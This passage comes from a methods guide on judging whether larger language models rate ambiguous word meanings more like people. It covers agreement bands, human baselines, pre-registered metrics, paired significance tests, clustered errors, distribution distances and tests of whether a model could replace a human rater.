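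The paper concludes that "model size isn't the determining factor", partly because the models it ranks as most human-like have 30 to 72 billion parameters, while some much larger models rank lower. Its full results look different when models are compared within the same family.

| Family | Parameters | κ | z | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1 billion | 0.560 | −13.49 | below the band |
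| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 0.686 | −2.94 | below the band |
| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | 0.812 | 1.34 | super-consistent |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 0.699 | −4.10 | below the band |
| Llama 3 | 70 billion | 0.811 | 1.43 | super-consistent |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 0.532 | −7.74 | below the band |
| Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | 0.753 | −0.96 | human-like |
| Qwen2.5 | 72 billion | 0.785 | 0.14 | human-like |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 0.730 | −2.73 | below the band |
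| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 0.798 | 0.61 | human-like |
| Llama 3.1 | 405 billion | 0.790 | 0.31 | human-like |
| GPT-oss | 20 billion | 0.765 | −0.58 | human-like |
| GPT-oss | 120 billion | 0.756 | −0.85 | human-like |

Size clearly matters among the smaller models. Agreement rises with each step up in size in Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, and every model with 8 billion parameters or fewer falls below the band. The benefit seems to disappear among the largest models. The paper's conclusion is a fair warning against choosing a grader by size alone, but it would be wrong to infer that a small model will do as well as a large one from the same family.

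Gemma 3 goes from below the human range at 12 billion parameters to above it at 27 billion, with no model of any size inside it. Counting only human-like models would therefore miss the rise in agreement with people from 0.560 to 0.812. Llama 3 shows the same pattern. The largest Llama 3.1 model is closer to the human average than the 70-billion-parameter model but agrees with people slightly less, although that difference is small enough to be noise.

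The categories also depend on the width of the band. Widening it from 1 to 1.5 SDs makes all four super-consistent models human-like. Narrowing it to 0.5 SDs raises the number of super-consistent models to six and lowers the number of human-like models to 12.

The SD is unreliable because three experts form only three pairs. The z-scores are also hard to reconcile with the agreement figures. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters has a positive z-score even though its agreement of 0.798 is below the experts' 0.801. The paper attributes this to the human average varying with the model in the group, but its formula for that average uses only the pairs of people, which should be the same for every model. The kappa values are therefore safer than the z-scores for comparing models.

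Han and colleagues offer two interpretations of super-consistency. The models may identify the right grade more reliably than any one expert, or they may ignore subtleties over which experts reasonably disagree. The study's results don't show which is true. The arithmetic of averages suggests that even a small effect of either kind could produce super-consistency, because a grader that always gave the typical grade would agree with each expert more than the experts agree with one another. If kappa behaved like a correlation, such a grader would reach about 0.89, the square root of the human average of 0.801. The four super-consistent models score between 0.804 and 0.813, barely above that average.

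### When the human score changes

People's scores depend on how researchers test them. Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025), in *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans*, re-examined a 2024 study by Dentella and colleagues that had found language models worse than people at understanding short English statements. One item says, in more convoluted wording, that Cleo kissed Alice and that Mary kissed both Cleo and Alice. It then asks whether, in this context, Mary was kissed, and the expected answer is no.

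People scored about 90 percent in the original study. Goldberg and colleagues suspected that these participants had looked back at the statement after seeing the question, so they gave the same items to 120 new participants. Half saw the statement and question together, and the other half saw the question only after the statement had disappeared.

| Group or model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1 | 100% |
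| People who could reread | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 81% |
| Falcon-180B | 76% |
| People who could not reread | 73% |

The same answers put GPT-4 and Falcon-180B, an open model with 180 billion parameters, below human level by one baseline and above it by the other. On a plot of accuracy against model size, one decision about page layout would move the point where the line crosses "human performance" by 12 points of accuracy.

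Goldberg and colleagues argue that preventing rereading is the more natural test, because people mostly reread when they have failed to understand something. That makes sense for claims about following speech or reading a text once. But a language model still has the statement in its input when it answers the question, so this test compares people working from memory with models that still have the text. For a claim about who reasons better with the text available, the 85 percent scored by people who could reread is the better baseline. Falcon's three-point lead over people who could not reread is also small.

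The answer key affects the human score too. About 40 percent of the items ask about actions that people usually return, such as kissing, hugging and greeting. Someone who answers that Mary was probably kissed back is marked wrong for a sensible inference. People made more errors on these items, and so did two of the weakest models, Google's Bard and Gemini. When Goldberg and colleagues re-marked the models' longer answers from the original study, they judged a quarter of the original marks ungenerous or wrong.

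Experts and ordinary speakers can also set different standards. The 2024 study opened with seven unusual sentences and stated whether each was grammatical. The new participants disagreed with six of these verdicts. For example, they rated the grammaticality of "The key to the drawers are on the table" at 4.7 out of 7 on average, although the verb should be "is". The answers from the older models GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which the original study had criticised, matched these participants' judgments on five of the seven sentences. When Goldberg and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate similar new sentences as professional linguists would, its ratings moved towards the 2024 study's verdicts and matched five of them.

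## Checking and reporting a scaling claim

Anyone who claims that larger models do better or worse at a rating task has chosen a target, a marking rule, a set of models and a prompt. Readers can judge the claim more easily if the evaluator made those choices before seeing any results.

### Decide before running the models

Islam and Erana's three prompts and two metrics gave six trends for the GPT-5 models, including a rise, a fall and a peak at the middle model. Someone who picked a metric afterwards could have supported almost any claim about size. Even if size had no effect, six independent tests at the usual 5 percent level would have a 26 percent chance of producing at least one "significant" trend. (Tests on the same answers overlap, so the real figure would be lower.)

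A written plan should therefore include:

- the main metric and the reason for choosing it
- the exact band, including any minimum width and how to calculate the SD
- whether models may answer in decimals, and how to mark an answer that contains no valid rating
- the models, prompts and settings
- the smallest gap that would matter in practice

The evaluator can still report other metrics if readers know which one was chosen first, but should also report the share of invalid answers. Otherwise, a larger model that merely follows the answer format better will seem to have better judgment.

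The models should come from one family and one generation, preferably in at least three sizes, because two sizes can't show whether a trend is steady. They should all get the same items, prompt and answer format. Since a prompt can help one size more than another, it helps to run several and report the trend for each. If the claim is about the best attainable performance, the evaluator can reasonably use the best prompt for each model, but should choose it on separate data.

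### What to plot and report

The first plot should show every model's accuracy at each tolerance. If each item has its own band, a second plot should use errors divided by the width of the item's band. The evaluator should report any tolerance at which two curves cross, because those two models swap rank there.

The results table should give exact match, band accuracy, mean absolute error and rank correlation side by side, along with guessing baselines and human scores for each. For AmbiStory's test set, the reference values would be:

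| Measure | Random whole number | Always 4 | Best human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 20% | 24.0% | not published |
| Within-SD accuracy | 45.4% | 55.8% | 89.2% |
| Mean absolute error | about 1.5 | about 1.2 | not published |
| Rank correlation | 0 | undefined | 0.834 |

The two error baselines are estimates from the rounded human means. The best constant answer also depends on the metric. Always answering 3 gives a mean absolute error of about 1.1, and Wu and colleagues report 0.70 for GPT-4o, so the model was clearly better than a constant on this measure too. An evaluator with the individual ratings can fill the two gaps by scoring each rater against the others. Rescaled scores are a useful addition if the paper states the baseline and ceiling.

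### Whether a gap could be due to chance

Suppose models A and B answer the same 588 items, the size of AmbiStory's development set.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 422 | 60 |
| A wrong | 36 | 70 |

A scores 82.0 percent and B scores 77.9, a gap of 4.1 points. The 492 items on which both are right or both are wrong don't help to separate the models. If A and B were equally good, each of the other 96 items would be as likely to favour one as the other. The test statistic, from what statisticians call McNemar's test, is

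z = (60 − 36) / √(60 + 36) = 2.45

Chance alone would produce a gap this large, in either direction, about 1.4 percent of the time.

A paired test is appropriate because the two models answered the same items and tend to get the same ones wrong. They disagree on 96 items, compared with about 189 if their errors were unrelated. Treating the two sets of answers as independent samples ignores this overlap and gives a standard error of 2.3 points and a z of about 1.7, which is not significant at the 5 percent level.

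Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends paired comparisons whenever two models answer the same questions. The method works for any score that each item receives separately, including absolute error. The evaluator subtracts B's score from A's on every item and calculates

SE = √(variance of the differences / number of items)

In the example, the standard error is 1.7 points, so the 95 percent confidence interval for the gap runs from 0.8 to 7.3 points. A rank correlation has no separate score for each item, so it needs a paired bootstrap like the one Wu and colleagues used.

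A claim that two metrics lead to different conclusions about model size needs its own test. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4o's lead over GPT-5.2 was significant for accuracy but not for correlation. The lead in correlation could still be real but too small to detect, so this result doesn't establish that the metrics lead to different conclusions. To claim opposite trends, the evaluator should show that the confidence interval for the gap is entirely above zero under one metric and entirely below zero under the other.

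The number of items limits which gaps a study can find. Miller's formula for the number needed is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of the differences / δ²

where δ is the gap to detect, 1.96 sets the false-positive rate at 5 percent and 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gap. Miller's example needs 969 questions to detect a gap of 3 points. With the variance from the 588 items above, it would take about 1,400. AmbiStory's 930 test items could reliably detect only gaps of about 3.7 points or more, and many of the published differences between models are smaller.

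Models can also answer the same question differently each time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls this variation prediction noise and reports that, in comparisons between pairs of models, it is typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions. Miller suggests asking each question several times and averaging the scores. In an example with questions of evenly spread difficulty, two answers per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half. With a tolerance band, the evaluator must score each answer against the band before averaging, because averaging the model's ratings first would test an ensemble instead of the model.

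Another option is to lower the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. Miller advises against doing this just to reduce noise, because it changes the model's behaviour and can shift its expected score.

### This benchmark or similar items

A score can describe how well a model did on a particular set of items or how well it would do on similar ones. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy.

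If A and B each gave the same answers on every run, their benchmark accuracies would have no sampling error, and A's 4.1-point lead would be exact for those 588 items. Generalized accuracy is less certain because another set of items might have suited B better. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A claim that larger models are better at judging word meanings is about generalized accuracy, so it needs the wider interval.

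The calculations above assume that the items are independent, but AmbiStory's items come in groups. Sumanathilaka and colleagues count only 42 ambiguous words in the development data, about 14 items per word. A model that misunderstands one meaning of a word may get several of those items wrong. If groups have m items each and the differences between the models have a correlation of r within a group, the standard error grows by a factor of

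√(1 + (m − 1)r)

With 14 items per word and a correlation of just 0.05, the standard error grows by a factor of 1.28. The example's z falls from 2.45 to 1.9, so the lead is no longer significant. Miller found much larger effects on some popular benchmarks. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error tripled after accounting for questions that share a passage.

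An evaluator can account for related items by calculating standard errors clustered by word, or by resampling whole words instead of single items in a bootstrap. Collecting more words would help more than writing more stories about the same words.

Keller and colleagues also demonstrate generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each language model's ability and each question's difficulty together. For 22 language models on three benchmarks, this method often gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy. It can also separate differences between questions from inconsistent answers to the same question. The language models averaged about 83 percent on each of two sets of reasoning questions, but on one set they answered each question more consistently and their accuracy varied more from question to question. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, which the evaluator should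 check and state.

### When a developer tunes a system to the band

Under AmbiStory's rule, changing every 5 to a 4 can never make a correct answer wrong. If the human mean is at least 3, then 4 is within the minimum tolerance of one point. If the mean is below 3, then 4 is closer to it than 5 is. The same reasoning applies to changing every 1 to a 2. A developer who makes both changes to a model's answers may therefore raise its within-SD accuracy and cannot lower it. The changes would lower exact match on items with means near 1 or 5.

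To check a scaling trend, the evaluator can make the same replacements in every model's answers and score them again. If a large model's deficit disappears, it came from answers at the ends of the scale, not from putting meanings on the wrong side.

Wu and colleagues trained their DeBERTa model more directly for the one-SD band, using the penalty that ignored errors smaller than the raters' SD. The table gives both metrics for the model with and without that penalty.

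| Version | Accuracy, development | Accuracy, test | ρ, development | ρ, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the SD penalty | 75.7% | 67.6% | 0.587 | 0.492 |
| With the SD penalty | 76.7% | 65.9% | 0.606 | 0.435 |

Correlation, like accuracy, improved on the development set but worsened on the test set. Wu and colleagues suspect overfitting rather than a change in the data, because the raters' SDs were similarly distributed in both sets.

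Their selection method makes overfitting plausible. They list options for five settings, which allow 108 combinations, and chose the final version by its average of accuracy and correlation on the development data. The best of many versions usually looks better than it is, especially on data with so few ambiguous words.

The accuracy results are weak evidence on their own, since the gain was about 6 items out of 588 and the loss about 16 out of 930. The 0.057 fall in correlation is stronger evidence, but the SD penalty may not have caused it, because the version with the penalty also gave half as much weight to putting items in the right order.

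A developer who tunes a system to the band should keep a test set with new words and use it only once. The system should also improve on a measure not used in the tuning, such as mean absolute error.

### Comparing full distributions

Comparing a model's spread of answers with the human spread avoids reducing disagreement to a mean and a width, but it still requires a choice of metric. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) uses both the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how far probability must move along the scale, and the total variation distance:

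TVD = ½ Σ |H(i) − M(i)|

H(i) is the share of human answers that are option i, and M(i) is the same share for the model. The result ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no option in common. Like exact match, it scores a near miss the same as a distant one.

The two distances can therefore support opposite conclusions about the effect of model size. For example, suppose every rater answers 5, a small model puts all its probability on 4, and a large model puts 60 percent on 5 and 40 percent on 1.

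| Model | Total variation distance | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Large | 0.4 | 1.6 |

Lower is better, so the large model wins on total variation and loses on Wasserstein distance.

The mean is still worth reporting alongside either distance. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) points out that the Wasserstein distance doesn't directly constrain the mean. If all the raters answer 3, a model that splits its answers evenly between 2 and 4 has the same Wasserstein distance as one that always answers 4, but only the first has the right mean.

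Small groups of raters also limit how well any model can score. Suppose half the public would rate an item 1 and the other half 5. Five random raters can't split evenly, so a model that reproduced the public's distribution exactly would still have an average Wasserstein distance of 0.75 from the raters' distribution.

Distance scores also need to be compared with guessing baselines. In Leonardelli and colleagues' competition, one baseline gave every item the most frequent distribution in the training data. On sarcasm ratings, it had a Wasserstein distance of 1.17, compared with 1.54 for random answers and 0.75 for the winner. The organisers warn that these distances aren't comparable across datasets, because their maximum depends on the rating scale.

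The competition also had a task in which systems predicted each person's answer separately. This preserves information about who disagrees with whom, but it requires earlier answers or other information about the raters. Every rater in the test data had also appeared in the training data, so the results don't show how well the systems would predict new raters' answers.

### Testing whether a model could replace a rater

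Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, compare a model with individual raters instead of marking it against an average. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Leave out one rater.
2. On each item, measure how far that rater's answer is from the remaining raters' answers, and do the same for the model's answer.
3. Find the share of items on which the model is at least as close as the rater, and the share on which the rater is at least as close as the model. Ties count for both.
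4. Test whether the model's share is significantly greater than the rater's share minus an allowance, ε, for the model being cheaper.
5. Repeat this for every rater, correct for the number of tests, and pass the model if it wins against at least half of them.

For ratings, the distance in step 2 is the square root of the average squared difference from the other people's ratings. For example, if five people answer 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5, and we leave out the person who answered 5, a model that answers 4 is 1.22 points from the other four. The person is 2.12 points away, so the model wins the item.

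Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.2 for experts. They recommend at least three raters and 50 to 100 items. Since the pass rate depends on ε and the number of items, they compare models by the average advantage probability, which is the average of each model's shares from step 3. This average is also better than the pass rate for plotting against model size.

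In these results, whether GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini scored higher depended on the task. GPT-4o did better at classifying word associations (0.73 to 0.59), but GPT-4o-mini did better at rating prompts (0.80 to 0.76) and skin lesions (0.73 to 0.62).

The test doesn't measure whether a model reproduces disagreement. Calderon and colleagues prove that, with this distance, a model that always gives the raters' mean gets a perfect advantage probability. Unbalanced ratings can also inflate the result. In one dataset of rated summaries, a small Mistral model had the highest advantage probability even though its ratings had a correlation of only 0.12 with people's. For one of the four qualities rated, people rated 89 percent of the summaries 5, and Mistral also answered 5 most of the time. Weak raters are easier to beat, so Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to describe the raters and report how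 well they agree.

The test is awkward for AmbiStory because each group of raters saw only 30 items. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) offers a version that doesn't need the same people to rate every item. It repeatedly resamples the items, picks three human ratings for each, replaces one with the model's, and compares Krippendorff's alpha for the all-human and mixed groups. By default, the model passes if the test can rule out, at the 5 percent level, that disagreement (1 minus alpha) rises by 10 percent or more. With AmbiStory's alpha of 0.506, that would allow alpha to fall by about 0.05.

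About 100 items were often enough. With the best prompt for each model, models passed in 95 of 201 model-dataset pairs. Google's Gemma 3 passed on 2 of 17 datasets with 4 billion parameters and on 8 with 12 billion, but two Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters each passed on 2 of 12.

Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2, since a random model can pass when it is below 0.1. Passing doesn't mean a model represents everyone. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed against all the raters together, but only one passed in each of 13 demographic groups. A stricter version of the test, for claims that a model is human-like, also fails models that make the ratings agree too much. A model that always predicted the mean could pass the ordinary test but fail this one.

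### Common symptoms and checks

| Symptom | Likely causes | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match rises with size but band accuracy falls | More exact answers and more large errors | Plot accuracy against tolerance, then replace 1s with 2s and 5s with 4s and mark again |
| Rank correlation rises but band accuracy stays flat | A high guessing floor, or a small model that answers only 2 or 4 | Compare with the best constant answer and count how often each model gives each rating |
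| The trend changes with the prompt | The prompt moves ratings up or down the scale | Compare average signed errors for each prompt |
| A score jumps at one size | All-or-nothing marking, invalid answers or chance in training | Use partial credit, count invalid answers and train with other random seeds |
| A gain in development disappears in the test | Tuning to the band or to a few words | Use new words and a metric that played no part in the tuning |
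| A model beats the human score | The model predicts the average, while each person gives an individual opinion | Score averages of several people by the same rule |
| The largest model falls outside the "human range" | Its total score is above the range | Look at the total score |
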